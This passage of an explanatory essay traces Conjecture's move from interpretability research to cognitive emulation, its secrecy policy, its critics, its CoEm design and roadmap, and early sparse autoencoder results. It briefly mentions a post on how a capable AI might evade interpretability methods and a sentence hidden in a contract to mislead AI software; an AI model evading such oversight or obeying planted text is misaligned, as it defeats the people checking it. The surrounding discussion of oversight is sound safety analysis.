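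None of this explains why Conjecture chose cognitive emulation over interpretability as its single agenda. One possible reason is commercial. Cognitive emulation treats AI as a kind of software engineering, so work on it can produce tools that developers will pay for. By late 2024 the company was offering a platform for writing AI programs as the first phase of its roadmap. Its interpretability research had no comparable product. This is an inference from what the company later built, and no one at Conjecture gave it as a reason.

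### Useful results, and soon

The retrospective contains the leaders' only published criticism of their own interpretability research from before the change. They thought the clearest sign of progress in interpretability was a new "affordance", something concrete that a discovery lets researchers do for the first time. By this test they rated the practical use of polytopes as "negligible", though they thought the work might bring such uses closer. They similarly criticized Sharkey's July 2022 post on how a capable AI might evade interpretability methods for addressing a conceptual problem rather than a technical one.

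The judgement on polytopes was fair, and little that happened afterwards contradicts it. The test is harder to apply to the sparse autoencoder. By mid-December the method had given researchers something new to do, but the team had only shown that it worked on synthetic data. Leahy and his colleagues wanted results that made them think "woah, that really works". Someone with that standard could reasonably have passed over the December report, although few methods would meet the standard within weeks of their first trial.

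The leaders also blamed the poor return partly on how they had worked. They had spent too long polishing the polytope paper, partly to attract funding and partly to avoid embarrassing themselves. They wrote that since moving to shorter cycles, the interpretability team had learned more in two months than in the previous six. They probably hadn't decided to drop the research yet, because this would be an odd thing to write if they had.

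The replies to the retrospective didn't encourage Conjecture to drop interpretability either. Neel Nanda broadly agreed with the self-criticism and didn't think Conjecture had yet done anything that got at the core of alignment. But Nanda saw many easy discoveries left in interpretability, some small enough to make in a day and write up roughly, and wanted more organisations to publish them. Alex Flint, an alignment researcher, questioned the hurry. Flint said the people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have done so by thinking about the problem for long periods, and asked how the team decided what to work on in a two-week sprint.

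Conjecture was in a hurry because it believed little time was left. In *AGI in sight*, published on 18 February 2023, about a week before the new agenda, the company gave a "significant probability" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in less than five years, or before February 2028. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. Conjecture knew of no remaining obstacle that it expected to last more than six months once developers worked on it. A commenter with a median estimate of eight or nine years called this absurdly far off the mark and saw several large obstacles.

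Short timelines are a stronger reason to drop slow research than to take up cognitive emulation, which Conjecture accepted was a slower path to AGI than the usual one. One reader of the announcement would have liked the project much more seven years earlier and thought it now needed "huge miracles" to finish in time. If five years was too short to understand existing networks, it was also a short time to rebuild AI from understandable parts. A belief in short timelines makes more sense as a motive if the leaders also thought that even successful interpretability would not be enough.

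### Leahy's case against interpretability

Leahy argued something close to this at MIT. The talk made two main points, one technical and one political.

Leahy's technical argument was that an explanation of the network would cover only part of what an AGI does. He expected an AGI to interact with the world, keep learning as it worked, and move massive parts of its thinking into its environment. People would therefore need a model of that environment as well to reason about the AGI's behaviour. He also expected it to reflect on its own thinking, so they would need a theory of how it thinks and learns.

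Suppose an agent writes a plan to a file on Monday and reads it on Tuesday, after Monday's activations are gone. A complete explanation of Tuesday's computation would show that the agent is following the file, but not why the file contains that plan. To learn why, researchers would also need Monday's activations, and if another program had edited the file overnight, they would have to understand that program too. Agents in 2026 work much like this, keeping notes in files, running code, searching the web and handing tasks to other agents.

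Several people questioned the argument when Leahy posted the slides. One doubted that an AGI would store its thoughts elsewhere, because moving data in and out is slow and the system would do better to improve itself. Someone defending the talk strongly disagreed, but accepted that this was a crux and that they might be wrong. Another reader suggested that a language model's environment is just text, which its training data already contains. The response was that Leahy was concerned with more general systems. Another commenter thought the problem was even worse than described, since AI systems can already call software that other companies control, or write new software and call that.

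A written plan is usually easier to read than a list of activations, so a system that thinks outside its network may be easier to inspect in some ways. But in the file example, something inside the network still determined what the agent wrote on Monday. Leahy's point is a good argument against studying the model alone, but it doesn't show that people could do without studying the model. The point also fits the agenda Conjecture had just chosen, because if a capable system's thinking is going to pass through external steps anyway, it makes sense to design those steps so that people can check them.

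The political objection does not depend on the technical one. Leahy thought most interpretability research would make AI more capable without leading to oversight. A company that learns how its model works can use that knowledge to improve the model or to decide that it is too dangerous to use, and the company has an obvious incentive to improve it. According to Leahy, institutions have neither the structure nor the incentive to resist capability gains and submit to monitoring.

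Leahy called the work of Olah's team brilliant but extremely early science. On balance, he thought such work was currently more useful to companies like Anthropic for "safety-washing" (making dangerous development look responsible) than for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

Part of this worry predated Conjecture's interpretability research. In April 2022, answering a question about the company's launch, Leahy wrote that serious work on aligning current kinds of AI was almost guaranteed to produce ideas that increase capabilities. The company still made interpretability one of its three lines of research. So the risk of advancing capabilities can't by itself explain the move away from interpretability, unless the leaders came to take that risk more seriously during the year or to expect less benefit from the research.

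The argument is stronger for some discoveries than for others. If a finding lets developers train an equally good model with half the computing power, it speeds up the race and does little for safety. A reliable way to detect that a model is deceiving its users would do more for safety, but only if someone acted on the result. A reader who agreed with Leahy suggested sharing findings only within a screened network of safety-minded companies, groups and independent researchers. The reader conceded that such a network might stop serving its purpose, because its members could take jobs with companies that build more capable models.

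The political argument also applies to Conjecture's alternative, since a company with no incentive to act on interpretability findings has little incentive to adopt a slower way of building AI. But a researcher who interned at Conjecture in the summer of 2023 later wrote that Conjecture assumed international rules would be strong enough to stop competitors from building unsafe systems, so cognitive emulation didn't have to be cheap or convenient for the big AI companies.

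The same account comes closest to an inside explanation of the change. The intern had heard that the company was pursuing cognitive emulation, but found that it was doing much more than technical research. Conjecture also wanted to offer the public and governments a different picture of the future from the one that AI companies were promoting. It objected to most safety research because this work added protections to black boxes that those companies would release anyway. The intern's examples included using interpretability to audit models. In Conjecture's view, such work might make a model slightly safer but still do harm by making the companies' whole enterprise look acceptable. Conjecture was unenthusiastic about testing models for dangerous capabilities for the same reason.

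People at Conjecture commented on a draft, which makes the account more credible. But the intern first wrote it as an exercise in arguing the company's position as well as its staff could, and it describes the summer after the change, so the leaders may have worked out parts of this reasoning later. One critic of the strategy replied that Conjecture's pessimism was a minority view even among people worried about AI, and urged those who shared it to test it empirically before acting on it.

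### What seemed hopeless in 2024

When Leahy and Alfour called reverse engineering hopeless in the roadmap, they were discussing how to teach a model new facts, not interpretability as a whole. They wanted developers to be able to add one piece of knowledge at a time, check how the model had absorbed it, and undo the change if it had unwanted effects. Their remark concerned developers who start from a model that has already gone through its main training and so can't know everything in it. They preferred to train a model on general patterns with as few facts as possible and then add knowledge deliberately, but this was too expensive for the company.

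Leahy and Alfour seem to have meant that nobody could make the complete inventory of a finished model that Elhage and colleagues had hoped for. But a partial inventory can still be useful. They made a comparison with the human genome, where doctors can recognise a few mutations with well-known effects although most of the sequence remains unintelligible.

Conjecture was still looking inside models. The roadmap mentions "neural debuggers", programs that analyse a network and its attention patterns to help engineers work out what is wrong with a prompt. The company had developed quite a few of these tools but did not consider them ready for wider release. This was a much more modest use of interpretability than the one it had planned in 2022. Still, it is evidence against the idea that the leaders had come to see all such work as useless or harmful, although private tools raise fewer of Leahy's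 political worries.

A remark made 21 months later, without a supporting argument, is weak evidence about the decision in early 2023. The sparse autoencoder report is better evidence because it dates from that winter. It describes concern about the resources its method required and a growing attraction to building models without superposition. Cognitive emulation takes the same preference much further, by trying to make a whole system understandable from the start so that nobody has to decode it afterwards. The report and the cognitive emulation proposal appeared about ten weeks apart. No one at Conjecture has publicly drawn the connection, and the report still describes sparse coding as worth pursuing, but this preference is a more natural explanation for the change of agenda than a sudden loss of faith in interpretability.

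### Secrecy

An infohazard is information that can cause harm by spreading. Conjecture worried about discoveries that would help someone build AGI sooner, and on 29 July 2022 it published its *Internal Infohazard Policy*, which was already binding on all its staff. The policy set three levels of disclosure. Each secret or private project had a document listing the people who knew about it, and ideally nobody else would know how many such projects there were. As coordinator, Leahy had access to all of them. If an outsider asked directly, staff were supposed to say that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why.

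The policy could have pushed the company away from interpretability because it discourages publishing findings that are likely to increase capabilities, and other safety researchers can't use unpublished findings. When Leahy posted the MIT slides, he added that much of his opinion followed from a lack of coordination and from the downsides of publishing in an adversarial environment. By August 2023 at the latest, he was connecting the concern about secrecy to his political argument.

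There is little sign that the policy hindered the team's work before the change. Conjecture published the polytope lens, the sparse autoencoder report and all the short studies while it was in force. In November 2022, the leaders told the team to publish faster and with less polish, except where infohazards were involved. The company withheld its sparse autoencoder code, but other researchers reproduced the results without it.

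Secrecy more clearly limited what outsiders know about the change. Conjecture reviewed the cognitive emulation post under the policy and withheld most of the technical detail, saying that other companies were racing to build systems as powerful and general as possible. Several commenters asked for a concrete research path and didn't get one. If the leaders had found a promising technical approach that winter, that would be a simple reason to drop interpretability, and the public would not have heard about it.

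### Outside critics and departing staff

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum on 12 June 2023. Its two authors, who posted as "Omega", described themselves as an AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They considered most of Conjecture's research low in quality. They thought it left assumptions unstated, relied on evidence that looked cherry-picked, and included isolated observations that nobody tested in other settings. In their view, all of it together would at best meet the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a full conference paper.

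The critics also thought the company had grown too fast and had no clear plan for balancing profit with safety. They questioned Leahy's trustworthiness, alleging that he and the company had presented themselves differently to different audiences. Some of this came from people who had asked for confidentiality, so readers can't check it.

Conjecture's executives called the post a hit piece. They said it contained inaccuracies, criticised outdated strategies, and referred to private conversations in a way that left them unable to respond in substance. They thought much of it stemmed from a disagreement over strategy, since Conjecture had criticised people in the movement for supporting companies that were trying to build superintelligence. But they agreed that their research output had been weak, and noted that they had already said so in the retrospective. The critics answered that more than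 90% of the post came from public information and their own impressions. They softened the tone, and within days they replaced their advice against working at Conjecture with a recommendation to prefer most other AI safety organisations. The non-technical author later wrote in *Omega's shortform* that they regretted not explaining why they were writing the series.

Both sides therefore agreed that the early research was weak, but for different reasons. The leaders had complained that it was too polished and of little use, while the critics found much of it hard to understand and wanted more rigour. A former colleague of Leahy's from EleutherAI thought that only a few of the company's posts had been as good as expected, including the polytope lens and the post on how an AI might get round interpretability. These were the two pieces of interpretability work that the leaders had singled out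 in the retrospective for having too little practical value.

One defender of the company thought it unfair to judge quick, preliminary reports by the standard of conference papers. This commenter knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's work on singular vectors and sparse coding, which a team of about three people had produced in roughly two weeks. The critics welcomed this but asked how anyone could judge an organisation except by its output, and thought $10 million and a staff of twenty was a lot to support on speculation. The post scored higher on the Effective Altruism Forum, with a net 154 from 136 votes, than on LessWrong, with a net 24 from 105 votes.

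The critics reported that many of the interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, had left after the change, and a commenter added that Millidge had left too. If the researchers had left first, Conjecture might have dropped interpretability because it had no one to work on it. Some may have decided to leave before the change even if they left after it, and outsiders can't tell how far the departures and the change influenced each other.

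No interpretability researcher who left seems to have published an account of why the company changed course. The closest is an essay by Millidge arguing that the idea of infohazards harms AI safety research. Millidge proposed calling an idea infohazardous only when there is strong evidence that it advances capabilities more than a typical paper at a leading machine learning conference, works on real systems at scale, is new to the field, and has no particular value for safety. Most interpretability findings would have particular value for safety, so researchers would be free to publish them under this rule.

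One reader objected to the demand for proof at scale, arguing that an important step towards a new kind of AI might look unimpressive, just as the first rockets flew worse than the aeroplanes of their day. The reader accepted that the demand might have been an improvement where Millidge had worked.

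## Cognitive emulation: the design and what was built

Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, was Conjecture's plan to build AI that works through a task much as a person would and stays within roughly human limits. Conjecture announced the plan on 25 February 2023, writing that it wanted systems that play chess well for the same reasons people do. A good human player recognises familiar patterns, considers a handful of moves and can usually explain the choice afterwards. A network that taught itself over millions of games may beat that player without anyone understanding how it chooses its moves.

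Conjecture wanted to build systems whose limits people could predict in advance, rather than an AGI that shares human values. It thought such systems would be far simpler to build. Researchers could then use them to speed up work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, ideally before anyone deployed the first AGI.

### The proposal of February 2023

Conjecture meant to emulate human reasoning in the way a computer emulator runs another machine's software, by reproducing the machine's behaviour without copying its circuits. It wanted an AI that people could trust because they understood how it worked. A given step of reasoning could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, as long as the step did what a human mind would do and nothing unexpected happened in the background. This differs from the economist Robin Hanson's "em", a simulation of a particular person's brain. An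 em is still a black box, so someone who trusts it is trusting the copying process.

Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands it, which includes most of modern machine learning and a good deal of human intuition. The company accepted that useful systems would need some Magic, but wanted to use as little as possible and to record where it was and why. It modeled this approach on the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that might misuse memory. Programmers who need to get around this restriction mark the passage "unsafe", so anyone looking for the source of a memory fault knows where to check.

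The comparison makes CoEm look a little better than it is. Rust's compiler checks everything outside the unsafe passages, but there is no such checker for Magic. Unsafe passages also tend to be a small part of a Rust program, whereas in software built on a language model, the model often handles most of the task.

Conjecture also wanted developers to know what a system could do before they ran it. The power laws that describe how models improve with size don't predict which new abilities will appear, and people discovered many of GPT-3's abilities long after its release. Conjecture hoped that developers who understood what they were building could keep its abilities within the human range.

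The company chose that range because it is familiar. Laws and workplaces are already designed around human limits, and people have long experience of what goes wrong within them. Conjecture did not think that people were inherently safe, or that human thinking would hold up under extreme conditions. As a test, it proposed that CoEms should be able to replace the people in any organisation without much changing how the organisation behaves.

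This is a demanding test. Suppose a bank requires two clerks to approve every large payment. The rule works partly because two clerks rarely make the same mistake on the same payment. Two copies of one model often would, so a system could check payments just as well as a clerk and still fail the test.

Finally, people should be able to give a CoEm a new task without it resisting or pursuing something else. Conjecture observed that people are fairly good at this. Speedrunners put enormous effort into finishing a video game a few seconds faster, and workers will do most jobs for pay. Conjecture expected this flexibility to come naturally with human-like thinking, and thought builders could mostly leave out emotions, desires and values. The post gives no evidence for this, and its example of paid workers suggests that desires do matter, since they work because they want the money.

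Conjecture said that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm with a CoEm. It published no design, for the secrecy reasons described earlier.

### Small parts and a person in charge

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) gave a somewhat clearer picture of the design. To create a CoEm system, developers start with how people already do a job, write out the reasoning as explicit steps, and build the most specific module they can for each one. They use language models sparingly and train them for particular, predictable tasks. Finished procedures go into a library of "macros", which users can read in ordinary language and edit when something goes wrong.

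Conjecture contrasted this with what it called the default path, in which a company trains the most capable model it can, tunes it to be as general as possible, builds agents on top and gives them open access to tools. It objected in particular to training a complete decision-maker end to end with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. Gradient descent is a good way to learn about the world, but when developers use it to produce a system that acts, a process they don't understand shapes the system's goals.

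The company claimed that its design would give "guarantees" about what a system will do and why, leaving misuse as the main danger. Guarantees are a lot to promise for any system that contains a language model. The design also relied on a "meta-system" that, with a person in the loop, could reliably build a module for any task a human can do. Building such modules would require much of the generality that Conjecture was trying to avoid, so the plan moves a large part of the difficulty into the meta-system.

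### Checking a contract in two ways

An invented example shows what the design changes. A firm wants to know the cost of leaving a software contract early. The contract began on 1 March 2026, runs for 24 months and costs £2,000 a month. Clause 14 lets the customer leave on three months' notice for a fee of 50% of the remaining payments, but a schedule at the back raises the fee to 75% in the second year. If the firm gives notice on 1 June 2027, it leaves on 1 September with six payments remaining and owes 75% of £12,000, or £9,000.

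An end-to-end model, given the whole contract and the question, might answer £6,000. A lawyer can check this against the contract or ask the model to explain its answer. But the explanation may leave out what produced the answer, and the lawyer has no way to find where in the computation the schedule stopped affecting it.

A CoEm-style pipeline might divide the work like this:

| Step | Who or what does it | What a person can inspect | Magic |
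|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the contract into clauses and schedules | Ordinary code | The list of parts | None |
| 2. Label each part by subject | Small trained model | The label on each part | Yes |
| 3. Extract the terms for leaving early | Language model | Each term beside the passage it came from | Yes |
| 4. Confirm that those passages are in the contract | Ordinary code | Any mismatch | None |
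| 5. Calculate the dates and the fee | Ordinary code | The formula and its inputs | None |
| 6. Approve or correct the answer | Lawyer | All of the above | Some, as intuition counts |

The pipeline can also go wrong. If the model in step 2 labels the schedule "pricing" rather than "leaving early", step 3 never receives it and the answer is again £6,000, even though every later step works correctly. The lawyer can now find the mistake by reading the labels, correct it and rerun the later steps. An engineer can add similar schedules to the tests for step 2. But the lawyer has to check the labels to catch the mistake, and still won't know why the model chose the wrong one.

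The pipeline also limits how much damage a bad component can do. If step 2 chooses from 16 labels, it passes on at most four bits of information about each part, too little to carry an instruction. Step 3 returns free text, so it could pass on almost anything, including a sentence that someone hid in the contract to mislead the software. No step can send an email, so the system can't cancel the contract however capable its models are. These limits are useful, but they come from restricting what the models can affect, not from understanding the models, and developers can restrict an end-to-end model in the same way.

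Splitting up the work can reduce accuracy. If the two model steps are each right 95% of the time, independently, both are right about 90% of the time. An end-to-end model that is right 93% of the time would be more accurate. If the lawyer catches four out of five mistakes, the pipeline's error rate falls to about 2%, but the firm has to pay for the lawyer's time on every contract. Much of the commercial case for CoEm depends on whether that review costs less than the errors it prevents.

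### Tactics and CTAC

By the end of 2024, Conjecture was describing its whole approach as software engineering. Leahy and Alfour defined a cognitive program as anything one could write on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern, expecting a reasonable result. They wanted to write, test and maintain such programs with the care good engineers give ordinary code.

Leahy and Alfour compared the current state of AI development to Oracle's database, as a former employee had described it. The database has millions of lines of code that nobody fully understands, so after each change the engineers spend days running millions of tests, then fix the code that made thousands of them fail. Leahy and Alfour thought AI developers were worse off, because Oracle's engineers can at least test one part of the code at a time. People who evaluate a language model mostly measure the behaviour of the whole model,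 and improving one score often makes another worse for reasons nobody can predict.

Conjecture's roadmap has five phases, the last of which is CoEm itself. The phases overlap, and the company said it had already done a fair amount of work on the last two.

The first phase was a web platform called Tactics. Conjecture's researchers had found that they spent more time on databases, logins and servers than on research ideas, so the platform handled those for them. A user could write a one-line program that prompts a language model for a random fluffy mammal, and the platform immediately made it available for other software to call. This was convenient but had little to do with safety. Tactics let users switch between language models from different providers, so the underlying models could be the kind of large, general systems that Conjecture objected to.

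The second phase, a programming language called CTAC (for "Cognitive Tactics"), was closer to the original idea. It was inspired by Ltac, a language for directing Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ltac has a command, "try", that attempts a step and, if it fails, restores the whole proof to its previous state. In most other languages, a programmer would have to save and restore the entire program's state by hand. Leahy and Alfour wanted similar commands for AI. In the contract example, a program could try one way of extracting the terms, find that a quoted passage isn't in the contract, and return to its state before the attempt. No command can undo an action outside the program, such as sending an email, so this works best for systems that finish reasoning before they act.

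They also had in mind one command to combine the results of running a procedure on every file in a folder, and another to choose the most relevant procedure for a situation. A program could track its uncertainty at each point, or stop and wait for a person if its recent steps looked wrong. With "reflect", the AI would write comments on a record of what it had just done, and with "reify" it would turn that record into a reusable procedure. Most of this was still a plan. Leahy and Alfour called CTAC an early proof of concept, though people could try it on the Tactics website.

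### Skills that people can read

The third phase concerned what Leahy and Alfour called horizontal scaling, which means adding tasks of about the same difficulty while keeping the system manageable. Their example to follow was Voyager, a research system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing short programs instead of controlling the game directly. These programs, called skills, do things like craft a chest or mine coal, and later skills can call earlier ones. Voyager gets better at the game while GPT-4's weights stay the same, and everything it adds is code that a person can read. Leahy and Alfour called this a crystalline learning system because learning takes the form of separate pieces of code.

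They thought reviewers could read the code before it runs, watch and pause it during the run, or study the record afterwards. In the contract pipeline, reviewers could check the fee formula in advance, stop the program when it reaches a contract in an unfamiliar language, and trace a wrong answer back to a label.

Voyager also showed how such a library decays. Alongside sensible skills, it accumulated skills for catching exactly five fish safely and mining copper ore with a stone pickaxe, and a second version of one for mining five coal ores. A good programmer would write one mining skill and let the user specify the ore, tool and quantity. With five ores, four tools and three quantities, that skill would replace 60 others, and a reviewer would have only one program to understand. Leahy and Alfour considered this decay the main problem of the phase.

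They proposed reviving old measures of complexity, such as cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple program is one more than the number of yes-or-no branches. A skill with ten branches scores 11, and a library could exclude any skill that scores above a set limit. This would keep skills readable but not necessarily harmless, since even a program with no branches can delete a disk.

Crystalline learning is probably the best idea in the roadmap because it makes one source of new abilities visible, but it doesn't do this for the underlying model. GPT-4 still selects which skill to write and when to use it, so someone who has read every skill in the library knows what Voyager can do in the game but not what it will do next. If a better model replaces GPT-4, the system may also gain abilities that never appear in the library.

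### Controlled teaching, then emulation

Code is too slow for tasks that should take an instant, too clumsy for a writing style, and awkward for facts that a model uses all the time. In these cases, the fourth phase would change the model itself through the step-by-step teaching described earlier.

Leahy and Alfour wanted to know both what information went into a model and what general lessons it drew, which they called cognitive provenance. For example, a model that learns programming from people's code may also learn some human psychology from the comments. Someone who wanted a narrow programming tool would want to detect and prevent that.

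They called their ideal starting point, a model with patterns but no facts, an "empty" language model. It is unclear how empty such a model could be. A developer could replace every real name in the training text with an invented one, so that the model learned how sentences about capital cities work without learning that Paris is one. But "people who are insulted get angry" is both a fact about people and a pattern in most stories, and a model that lacked it would understand much less text. Conjecture never trained an empty model, so it never had to decide what to count as a fact. It worked on fine-tuning existing models instead. Leahy and Alfour reported significant progress and said they thought they knew how to reach their goal, but they gave no results.

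The last phase, CoEm proper, would consist of programs that emulate human thinking. Conjecture's main example was mathematics, where researchers learn many proof techniques from one another and never write them down. A major milestone would be to turn such intuitions into procedures that software could reuse at scale. Conjecture expected experts to do this by teaching the system interactively, learning more about their own subject in the process. It left the questions of what human cognition is and how to reproduce it for "another day".

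### Whether the plan can do without interpretability

Conjecture had moved away from interpretability, but parts of CoEm seem to need it, including the requirement that a system succeed for human reasons. Suppose the training contracts for step 2 all followed one template, with liability in section 9. The model might learn to label section 9 "liability" regardless of its content. It would then score perfectly on a thousand more contracts from that template, but for the wrong reason. Unless testers thought to shuffle the sections, they would have to look inside the model to discover this.

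Controlled teaching has the same need. Asking a model questions shows whether it has learned a fact, but nobody can ask every question that would reveal how learning the fact has affected the model on other topics. Leahy and Alfour wanted to check how the model had integrated the new knowledge, which is close to a definition of interpretability. The "neural debuggers" they had built in-house were a first step toward this.

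The plan reduces how much interpretability has to achieve. A complete list of a model's features, the kind Elhage and colleagues had hoped for, would matter less if the model could only choose among 16 labels and a person saw the result. It would matter more if the model wrote free text or code. Ordinary testing might therefore be enough for a CoEm built of very small parts. But the systems Conjecture described had large language models from outside providers at their centre, and they would not meet Conjecture's own standard until somebody could explain those models.

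### Objections to the design

Many readers of the announcement complained that it listed desirable properties without saying how to get them. One wrote that the post read like a wish, and that if anybody knew how to make human-like systems without Magic, little of the alignment problem would remain. A more sympathetic reader thought the post at least showed that Conjecture understood why easy versions of the idea, such as telling a future model to imitate a nice person, would not work.

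The later documents only partly answer this. They describe a language with its own commands for controlling AI, a library of readable skills, and fixed points for review. A team could adopt all these methods without emulating human cognition, the part Leahy and Alfour left unexplained.

One reader compared the plan with Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model, which also builds general ability out of many interacting parts. The reader argued that having parts doesn't guarantee that a system is easier to understand or correct than the alternative, so designers have to show this for each system. The contract pipeline supports this argument, since its advantages come from the narrow outputs and the quoted passages. Six language models passing long messages to one another would also have six components, but would lack those advantages.

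Other readers doubted that human-like means safe. One wrote that people are hard to understand, hard to persuade and easy to manipulate. Another replied that engineers could edit a CoEm's internals, wipe its memory and run it through the same test thousands of times, none of which is possible with a person. These are real advantages, but ordinary language models have them too. A third reader was astonished by Conjecture's remark that society has long experience of building safe systems out of humans, given that companies run by humans were racing to build AGI.

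Human-level parts can also add up to something far beyond human level. Several CoEms could run in parallel, each thinking faster than a person. A thousand of them at ten times human speed would do 10,000 person-years of work in a year, and the institutions that Conjecture wanted to rely on have no experience with such a workforce. One commenter added that nobody knows the upper limit of human ability either. People were bad at arithmetic until they had a good way of writing numbers, and then became surprisingly good at it. Limiting the speed and number of copies would deal with the first problem. Conjecture wrote about limiting capabilities to a human-like regime but did not specify how many CoEms, running at what speed, that regime would allow.

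Another criticism, that the work would help nobody else unless Conjecture succeeded, is partly right. Tactics and CTAC were the company's own platform and language, so others could build on them only as long as Conjecture maintained them. The ideas about reviewing machine-written code are easier to use elsewhere, though many came from software engineering.

### Competing with end-to-end agents

Conjecture compared CoEm, its slower route to AGI, to Deep Blue rather than AlphaZero. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, needed a lot of hand-crafted chess knowledge. AlphaZero taught itself and was simpler in some ways and much stronger, so the comparison was not encouraging for CoEm.

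One reader thought CoEm would be harder to build than any other AGI, because it resembled the AI that people had tried and failed to make before deep learning. This reader also expected only a small gap between an AI good enough to help with alignment research and one that is very dangerous. Some other system would therefore become helpful first, and very dangerous AI would already exist by the time CoEm caught up. Another reader was more hopeful and pointed to the sequencing of the human genome, where a competitor started years after the public project with a different technology and finished at about the same time.

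Progress since 2023 has favoured the sceptics. As of late 2026, agents built on general-purpose models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they choose their own steps as they go. The announcement, the July 2023 introduction and the 2024 roadmap don't report a CoEm system's performance on any task, so how far it lagged behind such agents is unknown. But a buyer who wants a job done now has much less reason to write out the reasoning in advance than in 2023.

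The same agents have also made part of the idea commonplace, because people can review the scripts and notes the agents save, much as they could review Voyager's skills. It hasn't become common, however, to fix the steps beforehand, use the smallest model that will do and have a person approve the result. A CoEm pipeline could still benefit from better models, because its owner can put a new one into step 3 in an afternoon. But each replacement would bring in more Magic and abilities that nobody had bounded.

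None of this shows that end-to-end agents are safe, and Conjecture proposed an alternative because it thought they were not. It does mean that the alternative depended on international rules, which Conjecture was counting on, according to the former intern. Leahy and Alfour referred readers to a separate policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, for what such rules might look like. Without such rules, CoEm mainly offered customers reliability, and it had to compete with models that were becoming more reliable every few months.

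### The end of the company's work

Conjecture published little about CoEm after the roadmap. In the following two weeks it posted two tutorials for Tactics, one on writing a text-based game and one on copying Infinite Craft, a popular word-combining game. As of April 2025, these were the most recent articles Conjecture listed.

Conjecture's accounts suggest that it was running short of money. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of the company's official filings as of January 2026, puts its cash at £2.86 million at the end of 2024, £4.8 million less than a year earlier. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted about seven months. Conjecture did not disclose its revenue, and it may have cut costs or raised more money in 2025. It had 21 employees in 2024, four fewer than the year before.

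Its debts, however, fell by £20.76 million during 2024 to £376,000. The company can't have repaid that much out of its own assets, which were worth less than £9 million when the year began. Investors may have exchanged their claims for shares, which would have improved the balance sheet without bringing in any cash.

According to the filings, the founders incorporated Conjecture on 9 March 2022, so the critics' date of late 2021 can only refer to an earlier stage of planning. Sid Black resigned as a director on 20 December 2023, which left Leahy as the company's only officer. Alfour, the third founder, co-wrote the company's roadmap a year later but was not a director in January 2026.

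In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit he had previously advised. According to ControlAI's *Connor Leahy*, he is now its US Executive Director and works on policies to address the threat from superintelligence. He has briefed the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Singapore, among others.

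In June 2026, despite the change, Conjecture's home page, *Redefining AI Safety*, still described cognitive emulation as something the company was building and invited "unusual talent" to express an interest in a full-time job in London.

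## What became of the sparse autoencoder work

Within ten months of Conjecture's interim report, two groups had applied sparse autoencoders to language models, and their results made the method popular. By 2024, the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind were devoting much of their effort to it. By the end of 2026, both teams had shifted their priorities, and the hope behind the interim report, that the method would recover the features a network really uses, had mostly not been fulfilled.

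### The first tests on Pythia

The first group included people who already knew the method well. Logan Riggs had replicated Conjecture's experiments, Robert Huben had explained them, and Lee Sharkey supervised the project. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023), described autoencoders trained mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). Researchers also cite the paper as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), after the version presented at the ICLR conference. The loss no longer divided the penalty by the dictionary size, a step that had complicated Conjecture's search for good settings.

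Sharkey's team at Conjecture had planned to compare dictionary features with neurons and random directions. Cunningham and colleagues made a similar comparison using an automated score developed at OpenAI. GPT-4 read five passages that strongly activated a feature and described what the feature responded to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten other passages, half chosen for strong activation and half at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect description and about 0 for a useless one.

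Scores varied a lot. Among the first five features in one dictionary, a feature for the letter W and words starting with it scored 0.55, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. On average, dictionary features in the early layers scored far higher than single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and principal components. They also beat independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data is least like a bell curve. The lead shrank in later layers; ICA had caught up by layer 4, and in the last layer the autoencoder was barely ahead. Cunningham and colleagues thought the scoring method might be partly responsible, since a late feature is often best explained by its effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

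A feature can have a clear description and still play no part in what the model does. To test this, the team gave Pythia-410M sentences in which Alice and Bob visit a shop and Alice hands a snack to somebody, whom the model has to name. Other versions had Vanessa in place of Bob. They ran the Bob sentence and gave selected features the values they had in the Vanessa sentence:

x′ = x + Σ (c̄_j − c_j) f_j

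Here x is the activation, f_j is the direction of feature j, and c_j and c̄_j are its coefficients in the Bob and Vanessa sentences. If a feature for "Bob" has a coefficient of 2 in the first sentence and 0 in the second, the edit subtracts twice that feature's direction.

In layer 11, editing a few dictionary features moved the model's predictions closer to those for the Vanessa sentence than editing the same number of principal components did, and it changed the activation less. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. This is decent evidence that the sparse directions correspond to something the model uses, although it comes from one simple task and the comparison didn't include neurons or ICA.

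Two other results were less encouraging. When the team replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so the reconstructions had lost a good deal of the information the model uses. When the team varied the sparsity penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no bend to indicate the right setting. Conjecture had hoped for such an indication, and Cunningham and colleagues took its absence as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse parts.

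The method also worked poorly on feedforward layers, the kind Conjecture had studied. Sometimes a dictionary twice the size of the layer had so many dead entries that it had fewer working features than the layer had neurons.

### Anthropic's one-layer model

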